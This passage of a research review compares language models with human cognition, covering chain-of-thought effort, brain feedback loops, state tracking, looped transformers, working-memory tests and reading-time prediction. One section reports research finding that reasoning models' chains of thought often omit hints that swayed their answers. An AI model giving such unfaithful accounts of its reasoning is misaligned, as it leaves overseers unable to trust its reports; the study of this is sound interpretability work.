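A better test would use problems whose relative difficulty depends on the method, as it did for the two multiplying machines. Someone who rounds up finds 17 × 49 easier than 17 × 43, because they can subtract 17 from 850, while the school method makes the two about equally hard. If people are faster on multipliers just below a round number and a model's chains are shorter on the same ones, that is evidence of a shared method. A correlation over a mixed set of multiplications would not reveal a shared method.

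Mistakes can also help show whether people and models use the same procedure. A person who forgets to carry gets 32 for 27 + 15, and a model that used the same procedure should sometimes make the same error. Arthur found that people and models tend to fail on the same stories, but each story had only one wrong option, so people and models could have chosen it for different reasons.

The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* describes a comparison between how a model's confidence in each answer changes from layer to layer in a single forward pass and how people behave while they decide. The human measures included response times, deleted keystrokes and the path of the mouse. If a person first moves the mouse towards a tempting wrong answer and then turns back, the path records the order in which they considered the options, which response time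 alone does not.

Brain recordings offer a third comparison. *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* describes an experiment in which 32 people learned new video games in a scanner and reasoning models learned the same games. The models' internal states predicted the people's brain activity about ten times better than those of specialised game-playing programs did. But this advantage came from how the models represented the game at each moment, not from the reasoning they did afterwards. If that holds more widely, the written reasoning may be the less humanlike part of what a reasoning model does.

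### Does the chain report how the model got its answer?

All these comparisons use the chain as a measure of effort. Reading it as an account of the model's reasons is a further step. Yueqing Hu, first author on the effort experiment, had objected in PNAS that chains might be a kind of performance. On that view, the text helps the model produce its next tokens without describing the computation behind them. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain need not be accurate for its length to track difficulty. This seems right, since a student's rough working can show that an exam question was hard even if half the lines are nonsense. But they concede that the content of a chain is a separate matter.

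In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude's chain mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for lack of space.

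Other experiments test whether a model's answer depends on its written chain at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of a chain barely reduced performance. This seems to conflict with Xin's experiment on the lettered boxes, in which the largest models almost always followed a wrong arrangement that he inserted into their chains. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that can't track the boxes in one pass has to use what it wrote, but on an easier question it may not need much of the chain. The hints are like the easier questions, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it.

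People misreport their reasons too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments on this in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and give whatever reason seems plausible.

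So omitting a hint doesn't by itself make a chain unlike human reasoning. The parallel with the shoppers is loose, though, because they explained a choice they had already made, while a model writes its chain before it answers. Thinking aloud while solving a problem is a closer human comparison. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what is in their working memory at the time, even if they explain themselves badly afterwards. The 25% looks low by that standard, but the two can't really be compared, because people thinking aloud report steps they are attending to, and nobody knows whether a model has anything that corresponds to attending to a hint.

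Misreporting is at least easier to detect in a model than in a person. Nisbett and Wilson needed many shoppers to show that position mattered, and they couldn't show that it had swayed any particular shopper. With a model, a researcher can run the same question again without the hint, or with a sentence deleted from the chain, and see whether the answer changes.

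## Do the brain's feedback loops do something a single forward pass cannot?

A transformer can send a result back to its first layer only by outputting it as a token. A brain region can send its results directly back to the regions that supply its input, while those regions are still active. If these feedback loops let people compute things that a single forward pass cannot, this difference would matter more than the number of layers. Neuroscientists have studied the loops most closely in vision.

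### Images that take longer to recognise

When someone sees a cat, signals travel from the eye through a series of visual areas to the inferior temporal cortex, where the pattern of activity indicates what the object is. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, one sweep through these areas is mostly enough to recognise an object, even if its position, size or angle changes. But connections also run backwards and sideways throughout the visual cortex, and a returning signal can affect the area below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex also keeps changing while a still picture stays in view, according to *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*.

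In 2019, Kar and colleagues tested whether monkeys need these loops to recognise objects, as described in van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's 2020 review, *Going in circles is the way forward*. Kar's team identified images that a feedforward network struggled to classify but that macaques recognised as accurately as a set of control images. The inferior temporal cortex took longer over the challenging images, though it should have taken about as long over both sets if one sweep were enough. A recurrent network modelled on the brain accounted well for the cells' responses to the challenging images.

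Feedback could explain such a delay, since activity would need time to go round a loop before it settled, but cells might also respond more slowly to weak signals. Further evidence comes from masking experiments, in which a meaningless pattern appears just after a picture. The first sweep of activity is already on its way by then, but the pattern disrupts the signals coming back. Masking impairs people's recognition of partly hidden objects, but several studies found that it has little effect when the object is easy to see.

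The brain therefore very probably uses loops to recognise difficult images. A network without loops might still do the same job in another way.

### Three neurons in a ring

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, form a ring, and each becomes active one step after the neuron before it. Activity that starts at A moves to B, then to C, then back to A. After 100 steps B is active, because 99 steps complete 33 full circles and one step remains. With three neurons and three connections, the ring tracks the remainder when the number of steps is divided by three.

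To unroll this network, one makes a fresh copy of all three neurons for every step. The connection from A to B now runs from A in one copy to B in the next, and the connection from C to A runs forward in the same way. The result has no loops, and after 100 copies B is active here too. In general, if a recurrent network applies the same function $f$ to its state at every step, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}) = \underbrace{f(f(\cdots f}_{t\text{ times}}(s_0)\cdots))$$

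and a feedforward network with $t$ layers, each of which computes $f$, gives the same answer.

Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent. One that ran forever would need an infinitely deep equivalent, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that no brain runs forever. They conclude that no task requires recurrence, and that people who think otherwise confuse what a network computes with how it is built. They accept that recurrent networks need fewer neurons and less memory, and have advantages in energy use and flexibility.

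Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte had accepted the equivalence three years earlier but drew a different lesson, that a recurrent network small enough to fit in a skull may be too large once unrolled. Unrolled for 100 steps, the ring needs 300 neurons and 300 connections, not counting its starting state. A brain has to grow and power every connection, and either learn its strength or encode it in the genes.

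They also argue that the running time of a recurrent network need not be fixed in advance. The ring can take a 101st step without any new parts, while the unrolled version would need a 101st copy. At the rate estimated earlier, about a hundred cells in a row in half a second, a brain would take more than eleven million steps in sixteen waking hours.

A flexible running time also saves computation on easy cases. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network, built by Spoerer and colleagues, that stops once its confidence about what an image shows passes a threshold. Adjusting the threshold let this one network match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using about as much computation on average as each of them. The recurrent network was more flexible but no more accurate for the same amount of computation, which supports Wichmann and Geirhos's view of what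 networks can compute.

If loops gave the brain a special ability with difficult images, one might also expect networks with loops to respond more like people. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 vision networks, some with loops, with 218 people at sorting pictures into eight categories. People saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, and the researchers made the pictures harder in 16 ways, such as hiding 40% or 80% of the object. Larger networks did better whether or not they had loops, and the changes that made the task hard for them were more similar to those that made it hard for people. Among the networks with loops, the larger ones were worse at reproducing the specific mistakes that people made.

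Maniquet and colleagues' recurrent networks performed similarly whatever kind of loop they contained, so these networks may be poor imitations of the cortex. They also cite studies in which recurrent networks predicted human response times and brain activity better than feedforward networks of the same size. The evidence from vision is therefore mixed on whether loops make a network more humanlike, and gives little reason to think that recognising a difficult image requires loops.

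### A result that climbs through the layers

Unrolling a network requires enough layers for every step. A picture stays the same while the brain works on it, but a conversation or a story keeps bringing new information, and each piece can change the situation. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that transformers are badly suited to state tracking, which means updating a record of a changing situation as new input arrives. They write it as

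$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state after input $t$, and $x_t$ is that input. This is the ring again, except that something new arrives at every step.

Suppose a model reads a list of events, each one token long, and has worked out the state after the first event by the end of layer 3. Attention in each layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions. The model can therefore work out the state after the second event in layer 4 at the earliest, and the state after the third in layer 5. The state after event $t$ appears in layer $t + 2$, so a model with 80 layers has no layer left for the 79th event.

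Generating text one token at a time does not help because later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it, as with the two-hop questions.

Mozer and colleagues acknowledge several ways round this. One is to look up the answer, so if a story says that Ann moved to Paris and later to Rome, the model only has to find her latest move. Another is to keep separate records, so that changes to Ann's location do not delay changes to Bob's. A third is to merge events in pairs, as in the example of the cups, though Mozer and colleagues caution that training may not produce such a solution.

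They also think that the problem appears long before a model runs out of layers. Their main example is a 2025 conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user said that Fred took the day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank, then asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals. The model advised against sandals for fishing, especially at a river bank. When the user asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank, the model answered that it was highly likely. It had switched from a river bank to a financial one without mentioning the change, whereas a person might have said, "Oh wait, I misinterpreted."

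To explain this, they draw on experiments by Lepori and colleagues (2025), which translated the internal vectors of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, into words. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" mixed both meanings, and it settled on the river bank only in higher layers. When the model processes later words such as "ATM", its lower layers cannot use the settled meaning. They can use the general association between banks and cash machines, and the answer may be forming before the right meaning is available.

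This explanation fits the experiments on Gemma better than it fits the conversation about Fred. Gemini's first reply contained the words "river bank", so the settled meaning was available to the first layer in the next turn, and something else must have contributed to the mistake. Mozer and colleagues also say that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often, but they still see it as evidence of a fundamental limit in the architecture. If newer models share that architecture, the improvement suggests that training can greatly reduce the error, although the newer models may also do better because they write out their reasoning.

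### Writing as a workaround

A chain of thought gets around the limit of a single forward pass, and Mozer and colleagues accept it for deliberate reasoning, such as working through a calculus problem. They call it "a cop out" for small inferences that people make without noticing, like choosing the meaning of "bank". Someone reading a novel does not have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. When a model writes such things down, it also uses computation and fills its context window.

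They do not compare models with people experimentally, and they note that people also cannot track every possibility and rely on shortcuts. But their complaint bears on whether models reason by the same steps as people. A model that must write down "Fred is at a river" before it can use the fact at every layer takes a step that a person would not normally notice taking, even if both reach the same conclusion.

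### Why more loops do not remove the limit

A looped transformer has more depth, so it can track a state for longer. If the 80-layer model in the example above ran its layers twice, it would have 160 layers to work with, enough for 158 events. But each event still moves the state up one layer, because the loops run at every position in parallel, so the model still runs out of layers if there are enough events.

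To track a changing state without limit, the network has to send a result from a high layer at one token to a low layer at the next. Such a model is easy enough to run, since it generates tokens one at a time anyway, but it is harder to train. An ordinary transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, because the text already exists. With feedback, the model can't start on the second token until the first has passed through the whole network. An 80-layer model then has to compute 80,000 layers in sequence for a 1,000-token text, instead of 80.

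Researchers have tried to combine feedback with parallel processing. Some models process a block of text in parallel and pass a summary to the next block. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) use sentences as the blocks. State-space models pass a running summary from one token to the next within each layer. Those that update the summary by a purely linear rule are no more powerful than an ordinary transformer. DeltaNet, a related design, can track some states that a transformer cannot, and researchers can still train it in parallel.

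Latent-thought models feed one of the network's own vectors back in as the next input, instead of a token. COCONUT, by Hao and colleagues (2025), does this for several steps before it reads or writes another word. The process resembles a chain of thought without the words, and each vector can carry far more than the 17 bits of a single token. Whether a latent-thought model can track a state indefinitely depends on what it feeds back.

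### Small networks that refine an answer

Repeated internal computation has so far succeeded most clearly on puzzles. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) reviews several small networks that start with a rough internal state and improve it repeatedly before answering. Ge and Liao helped develop some of this work.

One of these networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has two parts. The lower part runs for several steps while the higher part stays constant, then the higher part updates and the lower part starts again. These updates keep the network from settling into a fixed state, as simple recurrent networks tend to do. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles used in the comparison of human time and model tokens, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% at its high setting.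 On Sudoku, the model's successive guesses broke fewer and fewer rules until they broke none.

Repetition seems to matter more to this success than the division into two parts. Ge and Liao report that a single eight-layer network, run repeatedly, did about as well on Sudoku as the two-part model. A later model with only 7 million weights outperformed the original. These results fit van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's point that loops can let a small network carry out a long computation.

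Refining an answer also seems to require repeated access to the question. Liao and Poggio's Simple Recursive Model gives each repetition a copy of the state at the start of the current run of steps, and it did substantially worse on Sudoku when they removed those copies. All these tests used puzzles with one correct answer. Nobody knows whether the same small networks would work for language, where a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways.

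### Looking for a workspace

In some theories, the brain's loops do more than add computing time. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it widely, so people can report it and use it flexibly. Neuroscientists think loops sustain this workspace with activity that starts abruptly (called ignition) and then reverberates.

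Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in a standard transformer, which has no loops within a pass. In its middle layers, they found a band of representations that the model could put into words, that affected its answers, and that it used more for flexible than for automatic processing. They did not know whether the network's depth served the same function as the brain's loops. To investigate, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the same kinds of test on two looped transformers and, for comparison, a standard one in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*.

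| Model | Weights | Layers | Layer runs in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 48, run 4 times | 192 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, then 4 run 16 times, then 2 | 68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 64, run once | 64 |

The method, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, is called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $v$, researchers compute

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

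where $h_v$ is the vector at that layer and $h_t$ is the vector at a later target layer. The matrix $J_v$ records how much, on average over many texts, each number in the later vector changes when one slightly alters a number in the earlier one. Multiplying a vector from the middle of the network by this matrix, and converting the result into words, shows which words the vector is pushing the model towards. Researchers can also change the vector along the direction for one word and see whether the answer changes.

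Both looped models had workspace-like representations, but they maintained them differently. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop the lens showed words such as "footwear", and from the second loop onwards it showed "Italy", which does not appear in the riddle. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in the fourth loop. Ouro's developers trained it to produce a usable prediction of the next word at the end of every loop, and each new loop seemed to start from that prediction and work out the intermediate concept again, rather than simply carry it over.

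Wang and Reid confirmed this by replacing the intermediate concept in a question with a different one and checking whether the answer changed to match. Replacing it in loops 2, 3 and 4 changed the answer in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for Qwen. Replacing it only in loop 2 changed the answer in 21% of trials, and in the failed trials the later loops had restored the original answer.

In Huginn, an answer worked out by the second or third run of the network's core stayed readable through all sixteen. This resembles the sustained activity that the brain theory describes, but Huginn was recomputing the answer from an encoded copy of the input that its core receives at every run, much as the Simple Recursive Model depends on its reminders. When Wang and Reid cut off that copy halfway through, the typical rank of the right answer among all the words in the vocabulary fell from 11th to 2,749th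 within one run, and then to about 40,000th, which is chance. When they substituted the input of a different question, Huginn's answer changed to fit the new question in all 30 tests, even when only the last four runs received the new input.

These results are some evidence that having feedback loops does not determine whether a network develops workspace-like representations. They are much weaker evidence about the brain, which neither study measured. Wang and Reid examined one trained model of each kind, and the three models differ in size, training, and design. Wang and Reid make no claim about consciousness. Not every test matched the theory. Qwen, the model without loops, showed the most abrupt onset, and they could not find one in Huginn.

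When they tried to measure how many words each model could hold in mind, they got fewer than three, compared with about 25 in the original study. They attribute the low count to the lens, which cannot detect information that a model is holding but not currently using to choose its next word. That is a serious gap for a comparison with people, because much of what working memory does is hold information until it is needed. A person can remember a phone number for a few seconds after closing the book, whereas Huginn lost its answer almost as soon as it lost the text.

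## Does access to the whole text free a model from human memory limits?

A transformer can access its whole input while it works, whereas a person who hears a list of letters has to remember them. This access should help models on tests of working memory, and on some they beat people by a wide margin. On others they make much the same mistakes as people, even though the letters they get wrong are still in their input.

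### Why people can hold so little in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of short-term memory at about seven items. People can repeat back about seven digits, but they do it partly by saying the digits to themselves and grouping them, for example by treating 1, 9, 4 and 5 as the year 1945. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that without these strategies people can hold only about four items.

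Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, note that psychologists have not agreed on why human working memory is limited. Perhaps the mind has a small store, and a fifth item pushes out one of the other four. Randall Engle and others instead think that people run short of the attention they need to hold on to what matters and shut out the rest. Klaus Oberauer is among those who attribute the limit to interference, in which items stay in memory but similar ones compete when a person needs one of them. For example, someone who has just heard two phone numbers may recall a mixture of both.

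Transformers store the text they are given almost perfectly. If they still make humanlike errors, then limited storage is not the only possible cause of such errors, although it might still be the cause in people.

### A letter in the wrong place

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back test, which dates from 1958. A person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Here is a short sequence with N set to 2:

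| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | B | K | T | K | R | T |
| Letter two back | – | – | B | K | T | K |
| Right answer | – | – | no match | match | no match | no match |

The T at position 6 is a lure because it repeats the letter three positions back instead of two. People wrongly answer "match" to lures more often than to other letters, which suggests that they remember the letter but confuse its position. They also get worse as N grows, and typical performance drops sharply at N = 3.

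Gong and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with 50 sequences of 24 letters for each N. Only 8 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would be right two thirds of the time. To allow for this, they scored the model by its sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of matches that the model recognises, $F$ is the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts, and $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that recognises 84% of matches and wrongly accepts 16% of non-matches has a sensitivity of 2, and one that guesses has a sensitivity of 0.

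GPT-3.5's sensitivity fell to about 1 at N = 3. Gong and colleagues interpreted this as a capacity of about three, strikingly similar to a person's, and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be partly similar. Neither telling the model after each answer whether it was right nor asking it to think step by step removed the decline.

This result is strange for a transformer, because a person with all 24 letters on paper would count back two places and hardly ever accept a lure.

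### Did the models understand the test?

A model may also fail because it is doing a different task from the one it was given. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models write down the earlier letter before judging whether it matched the current one, as in "k and a are different". This showed which letter the model had retrieved.

Given 2-back instructions, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat retrieved the right letter only 9% of the time because it nearly always gave the letter one back. Hu and Lewis then gave it up to ten practice sequences and corrected its mistakes, but it never got two sequences in a row right. An experimenter would conclude that a volunteer who did this had misunderstood the instructions. Google's Gemma 2 27B usually started correctly, but halfway through a sequence it was giving the letter one back more often than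 the letter two back. When Hu and Lewis inserted such errors into its earlier replies, it drifted further toward the letter one back. GPT-3.5 was also in this middle group, with 51% of letters right at 2-back and 43% at 3-back.

Llama 3.1 70B retrieved 99% of the letters at 2-back, 93% at 3-back, and still 57% at 10-back. Giving it worked examples of every easier version raised its 10-back score to 72%.

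GPT-3.5's apparent capacity of three therefore arose at least partly because it didn't stick to the instructions. But the better model's performance also declined as N grew, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. The written letter also made the test easier than the human version, since it gave the model an intermediate step. When Hu and Lewis had models recite the last N letters each time, even the weakest ones improved greatly. A person would not have time to do that between letters.

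### Does the model look in the wrong place?

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention spreads over too many letters, leaving less weight for the target, the letter N positions back. If the target's attention score is 1 higher than its neighbour's, the neighbour gets 37% as much weight as the target.

Gong and Zhang trained very small transformers on the N-back test, most importantly one with a single layer that computed a single attention average. As N rose, this model's attention became more spread out and its accuracy fell. But most versions with two layers, or with several averages per layer, scored above 95%. They warned against comparing these models directly with large pretrained ones.

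Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that a two-layer transformer could learn such tasks perfectly, while a varied set of pretrained models got worse as load increased. They attributed this decline to interference. The pretrained models' vectors mixed several remembered items, and performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content. The models' errors were also biased towards recent items.

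However, an error that favours a nearby letter fits both explanations. The model may read a neighbouring letter because its attention has spread, or its attention may land on the target while other letters interfere with the decision. Dongyu Gong, also listed as a co-author of both earlier N-back papers, tried to distinguish these explanations in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026).

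He tested 15 open models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained three solved sequences and then the test sequence, in which he supplied the correct answers to all earlier letters so that a model couldn't drift into another task by copying its own mistakes. He also checked which N-back rule best fitted each model's answers, and it was the right one in 76 of 90 cases. The exceptions were all small models at N = 4 or more.

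Even so, the median sensitivity fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 at N = 1 to 1.15 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models wrongly answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, but only 4% of other non-matches.

Gong looked for the heads, or parallel attention averages, that mattered for the task. He ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which flipped the right answer. He then copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the first run's answer. Once he knew which heads mattered most, he could check where they were attending when the model made a mistake.

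When a model missed a true match, these heads were usually attending to the target. They attended more to a neighbour than to the target on a median of only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In some of the other misses, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, and in the rest it pointed to the right answer but later layers lost that signal.

The result was different for lures. On 91 to 96% of the lures that models accepted, a neighbouring letter, usually the lure itself, received more attention than the target. Gong argues that this is expected, because the heads attend to letters like the current one, and on these trials the matching letter is the lure. To reject the lure, the model must also use its distance from the current letter.

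The models did compute the distance. Gong trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to tell true matches from lures. Given one of each at N = 2, the classifier would rate the match higher almost every time, while the models' own answers would do so only 63% of the time. The classifier also identified 95% of the lures that the models had accepted as matches.

### Sharpening attention and blurring the other letters

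Gong then altered the models, first by sharpening the attention of the three most important heads. For example, a weight ratio of 4 to 1 between two letters became about 8 to 1. The sharpening raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05.

To weaken the competing letters, he next found the directions in the models' vectors that encode which letter is at a position, and removed half of that component from every earlier letter except the target. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60. He left out two combinations in which the unaltered model was close to guessing. At N = 2 and 3, wrong "match" answers fell from a median of 23% to 9%, while the share of true matches that models recognised barely changed. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, and removing the target's letter instead eliminated most of the models' ability.

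The gain from blurring is weaker evidence for interference than it looks, because blurring the lure's letter would also help if the model had attended to the lure by mistake. The procedure also requires knowing which letter is the target, so it gives the model part of the answer. The small effect of sharpening and the classifier's success on lures that the models accepted are stronger evidence. But sharpening can't do much when a head is already attending to the wrong letter, as it usually is on lures. So the errors that look most human could also be explained by the model attending to the wrong letter and then failing to use the distance to correct itself.

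The finding about misses doesn't hold in every model either. In Qwen2.5-14B, the heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Gong found that larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five he tracked may explain less of what a large model does. He acknowledges that his account of the heads may not transfer to models with more than 14 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. Blurring did help more in larger models. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's sensitivity at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided score at N = 2. The study also covers only one kind of task, which uses artificial sequences of letters.

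The transformer architecture doesn't make any of this inevitable. Gong trained his own small transformers on the test, and those with two layers had a sensitivity of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the letter from N places back, and the second can compare it with the current one. As with merging the cup swaps, training on ordinary text doesn't seem to produce this short method. Models without attention can have the same problem. An older kind of recurrent network with a memory state of 512 numbers solved the test at every N, but with 32 numbers it got much worse as N grew. A state-space model declined even with 512 numbers.

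Gong sees a resemblance to the interference theory of human memory. People and models have trouble with similar things on this test, so they are close to complexity-equivalent. It is harder to establish whether they go wrong at the same step, because an experimenter can't see whether a person retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one.

### Fifty digits in order, fifteen in reverse

The N-back test is one of the few memory tests on which models score about as well as people. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights on several others. These include operation span, which requires remembering numbers while checking sums, and reading span, which requires remembering words while judging whether sentences make sense. The human scores used for comparison are rough estimates from earlier research.

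| Test | People | Range for the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 91% | 68–89% |
| 3-back | 75% | 67–85% |
| Operation span | 53% | 92–99% |
| Reading span | 48% | 66–98% |
| 50 digits in order | 0% | 99–100% |
| 15 digits in reverse | 0% | 0–83% |

De Langis and colleagues found no upper limit on how many digits models could repeat in order, whereas people can repeat about seven. This exact recall makes a transformer unlike a human reader, so some researchers restrict a model's memory when they want to predict how people read. The recall also does not carry over to the next conversation by itself.

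Models, like people, find it harder to recall a list of digits backwards than forwards. People manage about five digits backwards. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models had nearly perfect recall forwards, but that their performance dropped sharply backwards. Models that did better backwards also did better on two tests of abstract reasoning. Forward recall is plausibly easier because a model only has to find the digits it just wrote and copy whatever follows them. Models practise this constantly because text often repeats itself but almost never runs backwards.

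De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have plenty of memory but lack control over it. Another of their tests requires working out a rule for sorting cards, which changes without warning. People typically get 70 to 80% right, but every model did much worse. Reasoning models improved on one test of control but not on this one.

### Does recall hold up as the text gets longer?

Suppose a patient's record lists a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, and someone asks for the latest reading. The model only has to find the last entry, so it doesn't need to track anything. Mozer and colleagues listed this kind of lookup as one way around the state-tracking problem.

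Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how well models retrieve current information as old entries pile up. The models read a stream that kept giving new values to 46 categories, such as "tools" or "landform", in mixed order, and then had to report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of values per category doubled. At 400 values per category, or 18,400 entries in total, the largest models were still fairly accurate, but nearly all the medium-sized ones had fallen to zero.

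Most of the mistakes were old values. Under a light load, models gave a value from just before the right one. As the load grew, they gave much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared in the stream.

Length alone did not cause the decline. In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed only how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked to report two categories and less than 5% right when asked for all 46. Larger models resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not, so a model that accepts a very long text may not be able to use all of it reliably. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values made little difference.

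Wang and Sun contrast this with human experiments in which recall worsened and then levelled off as more outdated items accumulated. They suggest that people can detach an old value from its category before storing the new one, and that models can't. The comparison holds only for a few categories at a time, because people can hold only about four items in working memory and couldn't keep track of 46 current values. Wang and Sun's claim that the weakness is inherent to transformers goes beyond their evidence, since the large models' better results suggest that size or training can reduce it a good deal. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

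Models also struggle with long inputs on the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* describes an experiment in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 fell to near-zero accuracy as the word lists got longer, while people stayed accurate. The task measures how well someone suppresses the habit of reading, so the result is evidence about control more than recall.

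Models and people may also differ in which memories interfere with recall. Proactive interference occurs when old material disrupts the recall of newer material, and retroactive interference is the reverse. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that proactive interference impaired recall more in all 39 models tested, whereas experiments in which people learn pairs of items typically find the opposite. Old values also interfered with recall in Wang and Sun's streams. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that errors leaned towards recent items, so the direction may depend on the task. More than 97% of the wrong answers in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* contained no sign of uncertainty that could have alerted a user.

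Writing out steps can help a model with a long input, as it did in Lee's tests about people swapping rooms. Hu and Lewis's recitation experiment did something similar on a small scale. Each time a model wrote out the last few letters, it put a copy of them next to the place where it had to decide, so it no longer had to count back through the sequence.

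## Do models with restricted memory predict human reading better?

People use working memory whenever they read, because they have to connect each new word with earlier ones. A transformer can draw on every earlier word exactly as it appeared. If limited memory shapes how people read, restricting a language model's access to earlier words should make it better at predicting which words slow people down. Researchers have tested this against records of people reading ordinary prose, and the results conflict.

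### From probabilities to reading times

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a sentence begins "She spread the bread with", and a model gives "butter" a probability of 0.25 and "paste" a probability of 0.01. The surprisal of "butter" is then 2 bits and that of "paste" about 6.6 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, a word's difficulty increases in proportion to its surprisal. If each bit added 3 milliseconds to reading time, "paste" would take about 14 milliseconds longer to read than "butter".

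Psychologists measure reading difficulty in several ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to see each new word, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. In eye-tracking experiments, people see whole sentences while a device records how long they look at each word.

Long and rare words take longer to read whatever the context, so researchers first predict reading times from features such as a word's length, frequency and position, and then add the model's surprisal. The more this addition raises the probability of the recorded times, the better the model fits human reading. In Levy's version of surprisal theory, a model's architecture affects the predicted difficulty only through the probabilities the model assigns to words.

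### Transformers against recurrent networks

In *Human Sentence Processing*, Merkx and Frank (2020) expected recurrent networks to fit human reading better than transformers, because recurrent networks process each word as it arrives and gradually lose earlier ones, much as people seem to. They trained both kinds of network, each with roughly 9.6 million weights, on the same 85 million words of web text. Networks that predict words better usually fit reading times better, so they saved copies at ten points in training and compared the two designs at equal predictive skill.

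By the end of training, the transformers fitted self-paced reading times and a brain response to unexpected words better, but there was no difference on eye-tracking data. Merkx and Frank took the result as evidence for cue-based retrieval, a theory in which people keep only two or three items in focus and fetch others from memory when a word calls for them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb "are" provides the cues "subject" and "plural", which pick out "keys". A transformer does something similar when it compares a word's query vector with the key vectors of earlier words.

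The transformers' advantage in self-paced reading came entirely from the longer sentences, where a recurrent network has more to retain. That fits the retrieval explanation, but the transformers also did better on the brain data, which contained only the shorter sentences.

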